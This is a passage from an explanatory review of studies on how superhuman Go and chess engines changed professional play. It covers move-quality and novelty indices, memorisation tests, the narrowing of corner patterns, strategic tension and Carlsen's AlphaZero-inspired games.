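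One small exception to the flat line is the first ten moves of the game, where quality seems to have risen slightly in the 1980s and then fallen back. Shin and colleagues suggest that players may have found better openings and then dropped them because they could not tell how good the openings were.

### Moves nobody had played before

Shin and colleagues also asked whether players had become more willing to depart from known sequences of moves. They found the novel move in each game, the first to make the game's sequence of moves different from any in the earlier record, and subtracted its move number from 60 to get a novelty index. If a game's first nine moves matched an earlier game but the tenth made the sequence new, the index is 50.

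This index rose sharply after superhuman engines arrived, meaning that players were departing from previously recorded sequences earlier in the game. One would expect it to fall over time, because every game adds sequences to the record and later players have to play more moves to reach a new one.

The team then estimated how a move's quality depended on when someone played it and on whether it was the novel move of its game:

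difference in index = 0.598 × A − 0.608 × N + 0.515 × A × N

A is 1 for moves played after superhuman engines arrived and 0 for earlier ones. N is 1 for novel moves and 0 for all others. The comparison accounts for differences between players and between move numbers. The formula gives these values relative to a move that was not novel and was played before the engines arrived.

| | Before engines | After engines | Gain |
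|---|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.598 | 0.598 |
| Novel moves | −0.608 | +0.505 | 1.113 |
| Novel minus other | −0.608 | −0.093 | |

Before the engines, novel moves were about 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards they were still worse, but only by about 0.09 points.

The study's title says that engines can improve human decisions "by increasing novelty", which is more than the regression supports. Each game has only one novel move, so about one in 60 of the moves studied is novel. Novel moves gained 0.515 points more than the other moves, which gained 0.598, but this extra gain adds less than 0.01 points to the average over all 60 moves. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from moves the study does not count as novel.

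Novel moves may still have helped indirectly, if departing from previously recorded games earlier led players into positions they handled better. The regression doesn't test this, and Shin and colleagues list the causal link as an open question. Marc Lanctot, one of AlphaGo's developers, went further, telling Dharna and colleagues that the study showed players improving because of the engines' creative moves.

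A participant in Knotwilg's thread suggests a plausible reason the penalty shrank. Before engines, players could test a new idea only by playing it against people, and might lose because of some later mistake. Now they can check ideas with an engine and discard the bad ones before a serious game. This would make novel moves both better and more common, but nobody has tested the explanation.

### Did players memorise the engine's moves?

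Players could have raised both indices by memorising what engines play, without learning why. Shin and colleagues made several tests of this.

The team first removed every move that matched KataGo's choice. The quality of the remaining moves also rose after 2016, and the team concluded that players did more than copy the engine's first choices. But memorising could also produce this result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player departs from the engine five times, losing 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points. If the player memorises the engine's move for the two worst cases, those cases drop out of the data and the average loss falls from 3 points to 2, even though the player has not improved in the other three positions.

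Move quality also rose later in the game, from moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99 percent of games had reached a sequence that was not in the earlier record, so players could hardly have memorised the best move for the whole-board position. They therefore did not improve only by reciting opening sequences from the first move.

They also examined how players replied when an opponent stopped following KataGo's moves. For instance, if moves 1 and 2 both matched KataGo's choices but Black's move 3 did not, they looked at White's reply at move 4. These replies improved too, although a player who had memorized only KataGo's main sequence would have had no memorized reply to play.

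The last test checked whether players had copied their novel moves from engines. A professional might see a new sequence while studying with an engine and then play it in a tournament, where it would count as a human invention. The team therefore added 600,000 moves from games an engine had played against itself, dated them just before AlphaGo's victory, and recalculated which human moves were novel. The rise in novelty hardly changed, so players were not simply repeating those games. But if each game ran to 60 moves, the team added only 10,000 games, a small fraction of those professionals could have seen on their own computers.

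A competitive Go player argued in a September 2025 blog post, *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, that these tests measure the wrong kind of memorisation. Chess players can memorise whole positions, but Go players memorise joseki, which are standard sequences for one corner or side. The corners have little effect on each other early in the game, so two players can combine familiar joseki into a whole-board position that nobody has seen before. The post gives the example of a practice game that reached a position not found in recorded games at move 7, although every move through move 36 was one that the player had memorised for that part of the board.

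The post also argues that a well-prepared player usually knows how to answer an opponent who avoids the engine's first choice. Early positions often have more than ten moves that engines and people rate almost equally, and the opponent will usually play another of these. The post estimates that a typical tournament game involves only five to ten real decisions before move 60.

The tests can't distinguish understanding from a large stock of memorised local patterns, as the post points out. Still, a player who knows many joseki has to choose one that suits the rest of the board. KataGo scores each move by its effect on the whole game, so a wrong choice would lower the index even if the player carried out the joseki perfectly. Some of the improvement may come from choosing joseki better, though nobody has measured how much.

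Knotwilg, an amateur, describes learning from engines when to use a pattern. When an opponent approached a corner, Knotwilg had usually backed off to make territory instead of playing a pincer, which attacks the approaching stone from its other side. After frequent engine reviews, Knotwilg learned to prefer the pincer when the group on one side was already solid and the other side was open. A player can apply this rule to positions they have never seen. Knotwilg adds that professionals may learn differently.

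### When did the improvement begin?

Professionals could have started improving after they saw AlphaGo's moves in March 2016, or only after most of them got a comparable engine of their own in 2017. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) separated the two events using 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played from January 2014 to March 2020. It used the free engine Leela Zero to measure how much lower the estimated win probability was after the player's move than after the engine's preferred move. The average difference was 3.52 percentage points.

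This gap hardly narrowed between AlphaGo's victory and the release of Leela Zero in October 2017, but it narrowed markedly afterwards. Players could only guess at the reasons for AlphaGo's moves, whereas Leela Zero let them see the win rates of several candidate moves and the predicted continuation after each.

Shin and colleagues conclude that people learned from the engine's "reasoning processes", not from its moves alone. That may be too strong, because Leela Zero shows numbers and variations, and a player still has to work out why one move scores higher than another. Players could also check their own games with it as often as they liked, so we can't tell from the timing of the improvement whether they learned more from the extra information about each move or from the amount of practice.

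Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, said in an interview that professionals used to replay a finished game together and discuss which move had been the mistake. He said this had become "almost meaningless" with an engine, because the win rate showed the mistake directly.

Other things might have changed in Go at the same time, so Shin and colleagues also compared professionals in South Korea's military with those outside it. South Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months, and conscripts mostly stay on base, without a computer powerful enough to run an engine. After Leela Zero appeared, the gap between the players' moves and the engine's narrowed for professionals with access to engines but stayed roughly level for conscripts.

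Conscripts also had less time to practise, but this can't easily explain the difference, because ordinary practice had not narrowed the gap for the other players before 2017. A more serious problem is that conscripts played at most one tournament game a month, so a small improvement would have been hard to detect.

### Which players improved most?

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) expanded their 2021 study in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, which the Strategic Management Journal later published. They used Leela Zero to score the first 30 moves of 24,973 games played by professionals from several countries from 2015 to 2019, a total of 749,190 moves.

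They date the arrival of a superhuman engine to February 2017, when Leela, the forerunner of Leela Zero, received an update based on AlphaGo's kind of learning. They mainly compare the same players before and after that date, adjusting for the strength of their opponents. Before the update, the average move was 2.47 percentage points worse than the engine's choice. Afterwards, the gap was 0.756 points, or about 30 percent, smaller.

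The improvement was gradual. In a version of the calculation that allows for the earlier trend, the estimated improvement was about 0.15 points in the second quarter of 2017 and 1.3 points by the end of 2019. Most of it therefore came after October 2017, which is consistent with the Korean study.

Players also made fewer large mistakes. Choi and colleagues counted a move as an error if it lowered the player's win rate by at least ten percentage points. Such errors in the opening fell by 34 percent, and the size of a player's worst mistake fell by 22 percent. Errors this large were already rare, so the 34 percent drop amounts to one fewer error for every 18 openings.

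Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players, although the two groups had followed the same trend before 2017. Choi and colleagues suggest that younger people trust new technology more and find it easier to use. Chinese and Korean professionals also improved more than Japanese ones. DeepMind held no AlphaGo match in Japan, and people there searched for AlphaGo far less often.

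The strongest and weakest players improved by similar amounts. The strongest tenth reduced their losses by up to 44.8 percent, and the weakest fifth by up to 49.3 percent. So engines helped even the best professionals, who had few people left to learn from.

None of these comparisons has a group that never used engines. Older players and Japanese players had access to the same programs, and nobody recorded how much each player used them. Choi and colleagues argue that this makes their estimates too low, because some players in the comparison groups were also learning from the programs. This holds for the effect of engine use if nothing else began to favour young players in 2017. They also tested whether players had improved simply because they had gained another practice partner, and found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program much weaker than professionals.

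### Can engines judge players who learned from them?

Researchers used engines to judge whether players had improved, but the players had also studied with engines. KataGo and Leela Zero might both rate some new opening pattern above the old one when it is no better, so players who adopted it would score higher without playing better. Scoring the games with both engines doesn't remove this problem, because they were trained by similar methods. Cerioli and colleagues warn that KataGo may be biased towards engines built like it, and that some arrangements of stones systematically mislead such programs.

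The engine used to judge moves has to be stronger than the players because, as *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) points out, an engine at human level could not recognise moves better than its own. Superhuman engines also beat professionals, so their evaluations must be sound on the whole. But a gain of 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points per move is small enough that a shared bias could account for part of it. Bias is a less convincing explanation for the fall in errors of ten points or more.

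Game results offer a way to check for improvement without relying on engine evaluations. If all professionals improve equally, their results against each other stay the same, but a group that improves faster should win more. Choi and colleagues found that younger players won 53.1 percent of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5 percent from 2017 to 2019. This increase is consistent with younger players having improved more, though some of it would probably have happened anyway as they gained experience and the older players aged.

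### Does it last beyond the opening?

*Can superhuman AI help us improve?* accepts that the decision quality index more or less measures what it should, but argues that the gains come in the first 60 moves, which rarely decide a game between strong players. The post says that the 2021 study found no improvement after move 60, and concludes that engines have had a minimal effect on human performance.

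Shin and colleagues' 2021 study found an improvement in each player's first 50 moves, or about the first 100 moves of the game counting both sides. Their 2023 study, which counts both sides' moves, reports an improvement only up to move 50. The two studies used different players and engines, so the improvement probably faded somewhere between moves 50 and 100. Games in the 2021 study averaged 216 moves, and the curves from before and after Leela Zero overlap in the second half.

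Choi and colleagues found the same decline when they included later moves. Younger players improved by 0.203 points more per move than older ones over the first 30 moves, but by 0.050 points more over the first 180. The second average includes the first 30 moves, so the younger players' extra improvement over the remaining 150 works out to about 0.02 points per move.

Choi and colleagues suggest that engines help most in the opening because the board is nearly empty and players find it hardest to compare their options. Shin and colleagues point out that middlegame positions are complicated and differ from game to game. A player who studies with an engine is more likely to see the same corner pattern again than the same middlegame fight.

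The studies measure move quality by changes in win rate, which could also hide some improvement later in the game. White receives extra points, called komi, because Black moves first. On an empty board, the blog author's engine gives White a 60 percent chance of winning with a komi of 7.5 points and 44 percent with 6.5, so one point changes the win rate by about 16 percentage points at the start. Once one side has a 90 percent chance of winning, a one-point mistake hardly changes the win rate.

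The flat result after move 100 is weaker evidence against improvement than it appears, because the index is based on win rate rather than points. If a player used to lose two points on a certain kind of endgame move and now loses only one, the index will barely change when the game is already nearly decided. Better openings could also keep games close for longer, so that the same late mistake lowers the win rate more than it did before 2016. Comparing the points players lost before and after 2016 would be more informative.

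### How much is the gain worth in a game?

Choi and colleagues found a gain of 0.756 percentage points per move, which adds up to about 11 percentage points over the 15 moves a player makes in the first 30 moves of a game. The gain in the 2023 study, about 0.6 percentage points per move, adds up to 18 percentage points over a player's own first 30 moves. Using the blog author's figure of 16 percentage points for each point on the board, these totals are worth about 0.7 and 1.1 points on the board. The conversion is rough because engines differ in how much their win rates change with the score.

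Professional games usually end with a lead of much more than one point. The median final lead was 12.4 points in Cerioli and colleagues' sample of games since 2016. If final leads follow a bell curve with that median, one extra point would turn a loss into a win in about 2% of games. So a professional with a modern opening would have only a slight advantage over an otherwise equal player from 2015.

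This supports the view in the blog post that better openings have changed few results. After allowing for ranking and other differences, Choi and colleagues estimate that being young raised a player's chance of winning by 2.4 percentage points more after February 2017 than before. They attribute only about a fifth of that increase to better play in the first 30 moves. The rest may come from later in the game, where the studies find little improvement in win rate, or from changes unrelated to engines.

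Averages can also hide large differences between individuals. The blog author knows players who clearly became stronger by studying with engines, but describes a constant temptation to stop thinking while the engine is running. Researchers have no records of how each professional studied, so they can't tell whether most players improved a little or a few improved a lot.

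## What changed in the way professionals play Go?

Since AlphaGo, professional Go has changed most visibly in the corners. Players usually start there because two edges of the board help to enclose territory. Over the centuries they had worked out hundreds of joseki, sequences of corner moves that are supposed to leave both players equally well off. Professionals used to test these sequences over years of games against each other. Since 2017 they have been able to check each move with an engine, and they have dropped many of the joseki they knew best.

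### The early 3-3 invasion

Players often claim an empty corner with a stone on the 4-4 point, the fourth line from each edge. This leaves room for the opponent to invade at the 3-3 point, diagonally between the stone and the corner. The invader takes the corner, while the other player builds a wall facing the rest of the board.

Teachers advised against invading the corner in the opening. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) explains that the textbook sequence gave the opponent too much influence. Its last four moves, two by each side, secured the invader's corner but also strengthened the opponent's wall. AlphaGo invaded early and left out those four moves. Its corner was slightly less safe, but it could still escape along the side or finish the sequence later, and the opponent's wall was worth less. The teachers may have been right about the textbook sequence, but they had overlooked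 that the invader could stop partway.

Professionals began copying the invasion within months. AlphaGo played 60 games online under the name Master around the start of 2017, and by April at least one professional had tried the shortened invasion in an official game. In May the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, played on a 3-3 point against AlphaGo, as AlphaGo often did in its own games. DeepMind's *AlphaGo’s next move* (2017) says he did so with the third stone of the game, while The World of Chinese's *the alpha and omega of go* (2017) reports that spectators gasped when he did so on move 7. They may be describing different corners.

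Opinion on the early 3-3 invasion was unsettled at first. The European Go Federation's *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* said it was too early to call the 4-4 point a bad move, but predicted that joseki books would need rewriting. Some players were experimenting with ignoring the invasion and playing elsewhere. In February 2021, Resigning in Sente's *The 3-3 Invasion 1* described the early invasion as probably the most prominent change since AlphaGo, and one that amateurs studied as well as professionals.

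### The Magic Sword and the Large Avalanche

The Magic Sword is a complicated family of joseki in which one player usually ends up with the corner and the other with the side. Baker and Fan show AlphaGo choosing a line in which White takes territory but is shut in behind a powerful black wall. Most players would have rejected this without much thought. AlphaGo then approached the wall from outside, where the wall could be attacked unless Black used a move to reinforce it. Kim Jiseok, one of South Korea's top professionals, had played the line in a tournament by April 2017, and won.

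AlphaGo's games don't support a general rule that territory is worth more than influence. In another of Baker and Fan's examples, AlphaGo let its opponent have three corners and relied on influence across the whole board. In a third, it placed six stones along the second line, where playing brings "only defeat" according to a Go proverb. The stones surrounded just four points but kept White's groups apart. A wall's value depends on what is around it, which a joseki book leaves out when it shows only one corner.

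Players have abandoned other joseki altogether. Professionals spent years studying the dozens of variations of the Large Avalanche. *Joseki That AI Killed*, an anonymous teaching page from Go AI Unpacked, lists it among the sequences that engines "proved" to be mistakes, though an engine's estimate is not a proof, and the page says that some of the sequences lose only by a narrow margin. Even a narrow margin may be reason enough to drop a joseki that takes years to learn if a simpler one scores better.

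### Fewer patterns in the corners

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, calculated how common different corner patterns were in each year, using 52,507 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in the first corner where the players fought. The five most common patterns from before February 2017 quickly fell out of use. Professionals had rarely played four of the five patterns that became most common afterwards. The most popular of these five went from almost zero to 18.7 percent.

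Players also concentrated on fewer patterns. The four most common made up 8 to 13 percent of the total each year before 2017, and up to 37 percent afterwards. Choi and colleagues also measured concentration by adding the squares of all the patterns' shares. This sum is 1/n when n patterns are equally common, so its rise from about 0.005 to 0.05 is equivalent to a drop from 200 equally common patterns to 20.

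The strongest players converged most. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8 percent of those used by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 percent of those used by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because engines don't explain their moves, so only a very strong player can understand a new pattern and handle what follows. That is plausible, but the figures would look the same if the strongest professionals had only memorised more patterns, and they may also study with engines more.

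Professionals also dropped moves because a respected player criticised them, long before they had engines. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised the eighth move of a popular opening. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) reports that the move had a respectable win rate, but it vanished from professional play soon afterwards.

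Choi and colleagues have no comparison group of professionals without engines. But the share of the leading patterns had been steady for 14 years and then tripled just as engines became available, which is hard to explain unless engines caused the change.

### The first two moves

Beheim found a much smaller change by looking at the very start of the game. He took 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, turned the boards so that equivalent corners matched, and recorded Black's first move and White's reply. He measured their diversity by

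D = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where p is the share of games with each opening. D is the number of equally common openings that would give the same diversity. Two openings played equally often give a D of 2, but if one accounts for 90 percent of games, D is only 1.4. Players have used 256 different openings over the four centuries, but so unequally that D is 11.1.

Diversity since the Second World War was highest in the early 1980s and lowest in 2012. It rose moderately when superhuman engines arrived. Beheim also measured how much each year's openings differed from the previous year's. This difference jumped in 2018 and then returned to its level before AlphaGo, which means that professionals stopped changing their openings so quickly, not necessarily that they went back to their old ones. Moves 3 to 5 followed a similar course.

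Beheim calls the effect of engines modest and short-lived. This seems to contradict Choi and colleagues, but Beheim mainly measured the first two moves, which usually just claim a corner each. A player can invade at 3-3 only after the opponent has a stone in that corner, so this measure hardly captures the 3-3 invasion, the best-known change of the period. Players also had less to correct in their first moves, because engines trained without human games mostly chose the same families of openings that people had settled on.

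*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) uses Beheim's results to warn against blaming engines for the convergence of Go openings. Diversity was already falling when professionals moved from many small groups of regular opponents to a few large ones. The warning is fair for the first two moves but not for the corner patterns, whose diversity stayed roughly level until 2017.

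### How games can be both newer and more alike

Shin and colleagues found that professionals now depart from previously recorded sequences earlier in the game. Players can do this while also using fewer corner patterns, because novelty, as Youngblood and colleagues define it, is how much a single work differs from earlier ones, while diversity is how much the works in a set differ from each other.

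Suppose, with invented numbers, that players used to choose equally among 20 joseki in each corner and now choose equally among five, all of them new. Games would depart from the old record early, because it doesn't contain these joseki. But the chance that two games have the same joseki in a given corner would rise from 1 in 20 to 1 in 5. New games could still differ from one another for some time, because five joseki in four corners give 5^4 = 625 combinations, and players can vary the order of the corners and the stones between them.

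| Measure | What it compares | Change after engines |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty index (Shin and colleagues) | Whole game so far with all earlier games | New sequences appear earlier |
| Share of four leading patterns (Choi and colleagues) | Eight moves in one corner, within a year | From 8–13% to as much as 37% |
| Opening diversity (Beheim) | First two moves, within a period | Moderate rise |
| Yearly change in openings (Beheim) | First two moves with the previous year's | Jump in 2018, then back to the old level |

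### More fights left open

Corner patterns cover only the start of a game. In their October 2026 study, Cerioli and colleagues followed professional games for 200 moves and measured "strategic tension", their term for how much different parts of the board depend on each other. When tension is high, a single stone can affect the safety of several groups, so a player can't deal with one fight and ignore the rest.

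The calculation starts from KataGo's ownership map, which gives each point a value from −1, if White seems certain to own it at the end, to +1 for Black. Cerioli and colleagues divide the board into groups of connected stones and contested zones, which are areas of empty points that either player might still get. They then add a stone for the player to move at a random empty point and see how the map changes, and repeat this with other points. If the same added stones shift the ownership of two areas, the areas are linked. The strength of the link between areas i and j is

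w(i, j) = e^(−d/L) × |average of Δi × Δj| × √(Ei × Ej) / 19

where d is the distance between them and Δ is the change in each area's ownership. L sets how quickly links weaken with distance, and it shrinks as the board fills up. E depends on the size of a zone, or on how many empty points touch a group. A group with few such points is close to capture, so its links to other groups count for more.

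Tension measures how strongly a disturbance can spread from one area to the next, and is the largest eigenvalue of the table of all these links. For example, if four areas form two separate pairs, each with a link of strength w, the tension is w. If all four are linked to each other at that strength, it is 3w.

Cerioli and colleagues used games from major tournaments between 1980 and 2026, about 150 for each four-year period, and added up the average tension over the first 200 moves. The total rose over the years (linear trend, R² = 0.643, p = 0.002). It was fairly flat until 2007, climbed from 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its old level. In the middlegame, professional games since 2016 have slightly less tension than those of the engine Leela Zero and far less than those of the mixed group of engines in computer tournaments. The links between groups and zones, which make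 up most of the tension, peak at about 9.0 for these engines and 6.2 for recent professionals.

Beginners create a lot of tension by fighting at close quarters and leaving weak groups everywhere, and among amateurs tension falls as players improve. Cerioli and colleagues therefore argue that general improvement can't explain the rise in tension among professionals, and that professionals have learned from engines to keep more of the board unsettled.

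Tension began to rise eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, which is a problem for this explanation. Cerioli and colleagues point to early tree-search programs such as Crazy Stone, but those were much weaker than professionals, who had little reason to imitate them. Something else probably started the rise, so we can't tell how much engines added from a straight line fitted to the whole period. The peak in 2016–2019 is better evidence of their influence.

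Professionals have not become more like the tournament engines in simpler ways either. Since 2016 they have tended to play a little nearer to the last stone, further from the edge and more often in contact with enemy stones, while the engines do the opposite. Cerioli and colleagues take this to mean that the rise in tension comes from how players coordinate their stones rather than where they tend to put them.

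The measure also relies on KataGo's estimates of which player will own each point on the board. Cerioli and colleagues compared these ownership maps with Leela Zero's in 50 positions and found correlations mostly between 0.70 and 0.98. This agreement makes a quirk of KataGo an unlikely explanation for the findings, but both engines could share a bias.

### Training with engines, and what players make of it

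KataGo is the engine South Korean professionals use most, according to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026). Professionals spend hours a day playing against engines and reviewing games with them, 羊城晚报 reports. Players try to copy the engine's moves as closely as possible instead of developing their own approach, according to a magazine feature reported from the Korea Baduk Association in Seoul and summarised in AI Productivity's *A Decade After AlphaGo, Professional Go Players Train by Mimicking AI Moves*.

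This preparation has changed how professionals use their time during a game. Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less time on the standard corner patterns and more on the later stages, which they can't prepare in the same way.

Professionals began to try moves they had once ruled out, but in the corners most of them soon settled on the same ones. In 2017 many players had expected engines to make Go more varied. Zhou Ruiyang, a former world champion, told Baker and Fan that AlphaGo made players feel freer and that "no move is impossible to play anymore". When DeepMind released 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, another world champion, Shi Yue, said they were how he imagined games from far in the future.

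Lee Sedol, now retired, emphasises how much stronger players have become. In *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026), he calls the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo the difference between heaven and earth, and says Go has shown how quickly people improve when they learn from AI.

Others worry about creativity. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* traces this debate to players copying engines at the expense of their own style. Beheim adds that engines are built only to win, so their advice doesn't reflect whether a game is elegant, exciting or exhausting to play.

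Players may also be losing a way of learning from each other. Beheim notes that opponents usually review a game together afterwards and exchange ideas, which is how different groups of players could develop different openings. If players instead review their games separately with KataGo, they will probably all get the same analysis.

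## Did chess players take up AlphaZero's ideas?

Chess players had trained with superhuman engines for about ten years before AlphaZero appeared, while Go professionals had never had one. Even so, some of the best chess players took up its ideas, most openly Magnus Carlsen, then world champion. But a study of 11.6 million moves from elite games found no improvement in the quality of play after 2017.

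### AlphaZero's games or the engines that followed?

*Diversifying AI*, a 2023 DeepMind paper, credits AlphaZero with influencing professional players' style. It cites *AlphaZero Ideas*, a 2022 study by Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta.

Comparing human games from before and after December 2017 would mix the effect of AlphaZero's games with the effects of a book and new engines. DeepMind released ten of AlphaZero's games that month and about 200 more a year later, and Sadler and Regan's book *Game Changer* followed in January 2019. Leela Chess Zero arrived in 2018, and Stockfish got its neural network in 2020. The effect of the first ten games alone could be studied only in the first months of 2018, before Leela became strong.

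Tracing a particular move from an AlphaZero game to a human game is more convincing. Even then, the player's team may have found the move independently using Leela, so the best evidence comes from people who know how the player prepared.

### Carlsen's games in 2019

At a tournament in Stavanger in June 2019, Carlsen told a press conference that he had become "a very different player in terms of style". *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) quotes him calling AlphaZero "my hero". According to Nielsen, the head of his analysis team, Carlsen also credited the Russian grandmaster Daniil Dubov.

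In Stavanger, Carlsen played White against Shakhriyar Mamedyarov, who chose the Grünfeld Defence. Carlsen answered with AlphaZero's favourite line, let Mamedyarov take the pawn on a2 and pushed his own h-pawn to h6 on moves 13 to 15. Black's bishop retreated to the corner on h8, beside the king, which then had no square to move to. A white pawn on e5 soon blocked the bishop's diagonal. Nielsen considers Black strategically lost here despite the extra pawn, but Mamedyarov drew the game.

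Two months earlier, Mamedyarov could have tried something similar against Carlsen by pushing his black pawn from h4 to h3, next to White's king. He kept it back and used his rook to put pressure on the h-file, and that game was also drawn. Nielsen believes AlphaZero would have pushed the pawn, and recalls that the position got no attention in the live commentary or at the press conference. Stockfish gave the push a poor score at first, then scored it as level, as it did several other moves.

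Carlsen also began to put his king in places that looked unsafe. Against Levon Aronian in Zagreb, he reached a position where White had always castled kingside, behind a row of pawns. Carlsen castled queenside instead. His king on c1 had little cover, but it had four free squares, while Black's king had two. Sadler and Regan had found that AlphaZero seemed to value such freedom. The move also let Carlsen attack on the kingside with his h-pawn and a rook. Aronian defended well and drew. Nielsen thinks queenside castling was a good alternative, but doesn't claim it was better than the usual move.

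AlphaZero also changed the assessment of some openings. In one line against the Grünfeld, Black usually played 10...Nb4, and White kept control of the position and sometimes built an attack. In a training game, AlphaZero instead offered a pawn with 10...f4 to gain time and free its pieces. Carlsen played 10...f4 against Wesley So in a fast tiebreak game and drew, which counts as a win for Black in that format. AlphaZero's training game started from the position after 9...f5, so it had not chosen the opening. It rated that position poorly for Black, and 10...f4 was the best move it could find.

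In the Anti-Moscow Gambit, White gives up a pawn for long-term pressure. When the opening was popular in 2007, White pushed the h-pawn later or not at all, but AlphaZero pushed it at move 9. Carlsen copied this against Maxim Matlakov, who departed from AlphaZero's game at move 13 by putting his queen on a different square, so Carlsen had to apply the idea himself. Nielsen judges that Carlsen had the right plan at move 21 but chose the wrong move to carry it out, and that Black was objectively fine afterwards. Matlakov, short of time, made a mistake at move 26. Carlsen missed the strongest reply but still won.

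These games show that Carlsen used AlphaZero's ideas, though Nielsen chose the games to illustrate that point, and Carlsen had been pushing his h-pawn at enemy kings since at least 2007. The games also suggest why a player might adopt ideas that an engine rates no higher than the usual ones. Matlakov's position was sound but hard to defend with little time left. A move that creates such problems can be worth playing against a person even if it gains nothing against Stockfish.

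### What earlier chess computers taught

The first commercial chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977, but Soviet players could hardly get one before 1989. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this delay to estimate how much the machines helped players. They compared how ratings changed in the two regions, using more than 500,000 tournament games played by about 20,000 players from 1970 to 2000.

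Access to chess computers raised a player's rating by about 11 points on average. By the Elo formula, a player with that gain would score about one and a half more points in a hundred games against a previously equal opponent. Western players pulled ahead after 1977, and the difference disappeared after 1989. The estimate covers all players in regions where computers were on sale, including those who never used one, so players who trained with them probably gained more.

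Soviet chess changed in many other ways around 1989, which could explain part of the catching up. But only players weaker than the best computer on sale that year gained, and general economic or political changes would not obviously produce that pattern. The gain was also larger where players had fewer local tournaments, which suggests that the computers were replacing scarce human opponents.

Players with access to computers were, however, less likely than players without them to win after their opponent blundered. Gaessler and Piezunka suggest that people who train against a machine see fewer of the mistakes that tired or distracted humans make, and so get less practice at punishing them.

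Chess engines on home computers reached the level of the best humans between 2002 and 2006. If players learn mainly from machines stronger than themselves, the best grandmasters should have begun to benefit around then. By the time AlphaZero appeared, every grandmaster had long been able to train with a stronger engine.

### Did elite players' moves get better?

Bilalić and colleagues looked for improvements in the games of three groups from 1985 to 2021: the world's top 20 players in each year, the top 20 under the age of 20 and the top 20 over 65. They compared each move with Stockfish 16's choice. Their main measure was accuracy, a score for the whole game that falls when a player's moves leave them with worse chances than the engine's moves would have. They had predicted that the top players and the juniors would gain more from engines than the seniors would.

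The top 20 began to improve in the mid-1990s and levelled off in the early 2010s. Their share of moves matching Stockfish's choice rose by only about two percentage points between 1995 and 2010. Juniors improved abruptly around 1999, when personal computers, strong engines and the internet were all spreading, so the study can't tell which of these helped. Neither group improved after the neural-network engines arrived. Seniors did get better, but they started before those engines came out, and the data on them are sparse. (An introductory passage in the article still describes a marked improvement in the late 2010s, which its own results contradict.)

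Accuracy among the top 20 players correlated at 0.75 with the strength of the best available engine. This is weak evidence that engines caused the improvement, because any two things that rise over the same 37 years will be correlated.

Players' accuracy even fell in 2020 and 2021. The pandemic, which moved tournaments online, and a trend towards shorter games are likelier causes than the arrival of Leela. Bilalić and colleagues say that Leela became available in those years, but also that it had been available since 2018.

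Carlsen went 125 games without a loss between July 2018 and October 2020, winning 42 and drawing 83. His accuracy in 2018 and 2019 was among the best of his career but slightly below its peak in 2012 and 2013.

A change in style like Carlsen's might not show up in these figures. The study leaves out each player's first ten moves, where players focus much of their engine preparation. It also gives no credit for choosing an unusual move that Stockfish rates the same as the ordinary one, as with Mamedyarov's h-pawn. A player who seeks complicated positions will probably make more mistakes, as Carlsen did against Matlakov, and those mistakes could hide some improvement.

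### More draws after 2020

The newest study, *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026), covers 3.9 million games played at slow time controls from March 2015 to November 2023, mostly by ordinary tournament players. About 24 percent of games were draws until early 2020, and about 28 percent were draws after regular play resumed in September 2021. Stockfish 12, the first version of Stockfish with a neural network, came out between those dates, in September 2020. It ran on ordinary laptops and was about 130 points stronger than the previous version.

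The players' ratings hardly changed, but ratings needn't rise when everyone improves together. Suppose two equal players play 100 games against each other, winning 38 each and drawing 24. If both improve and then win 36 each and draw 28, each still scores 50 points, so their ratings stay the same.

Stronger players draw more often, so Ben-Moshe and Genesove asked which ratings before the pandemic went with the results that players were getting after it. The best fit was

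f(R) = 559.9 + 0.792 × R

where R is a player's rating after the pandemic and f(R) is the earlier rating with similar results.

| Rating after the pandemic | Equivalent rating before it | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 1906 | 206 |
| 2000 | 2144 | 144 |
| 2300 | 2382 | 82 |

If the extra draws came from stronger play, weaker players improved most. Ben-Moshe and Genesove fitted the formula to games where the players' average rating was between 1700 and 2300. If the formula held at higher ratings, the gain would reach zero at about 2690, just below the level of the world's top 20. That would agree with the lack of improvement Bilalić and colleagues found, but the straight line may not hold that far.

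The extra draws may have had other causes, such as players becoming more cautious during the pandemic or switching to safer openings, without getting any stronger. Ben-Moshe and Genesove rule out a change in who played whom as the cause, because draws also rose by about four percentage points among pairs who had already played each other with the same colours before the pandemic. But their data include only the results of the games, not the moves or who used an engine. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of Stockfish 12 from the effects of other lasting changes that began in the same period.

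The share of draws stayed flat from 2015 to early 2020, so AlphaZero's games, the book *Game Changer* and the first two years of Leela had no visible effect on it. In Go, too, professionals improved markedly only once they had an engine of their own.

### Why Go changed more

Go players had much more catching up to do than chess players. By the ratings Bilalić and colleagues cite, the best earlier Go program, Crazy Stone, was nearly 2,000 points below the best human, and AlphaZero was more than 1,000 points above. In chess, the best engines already led the best humans by about 200 points before neural networks arrived, and Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the new engines added fewer than 30 points. That estimate looks low beside the 130 points Ben-Moshe and Genesove give for Stockfish 12 alone, but both figures are far smaller than the change in Go.

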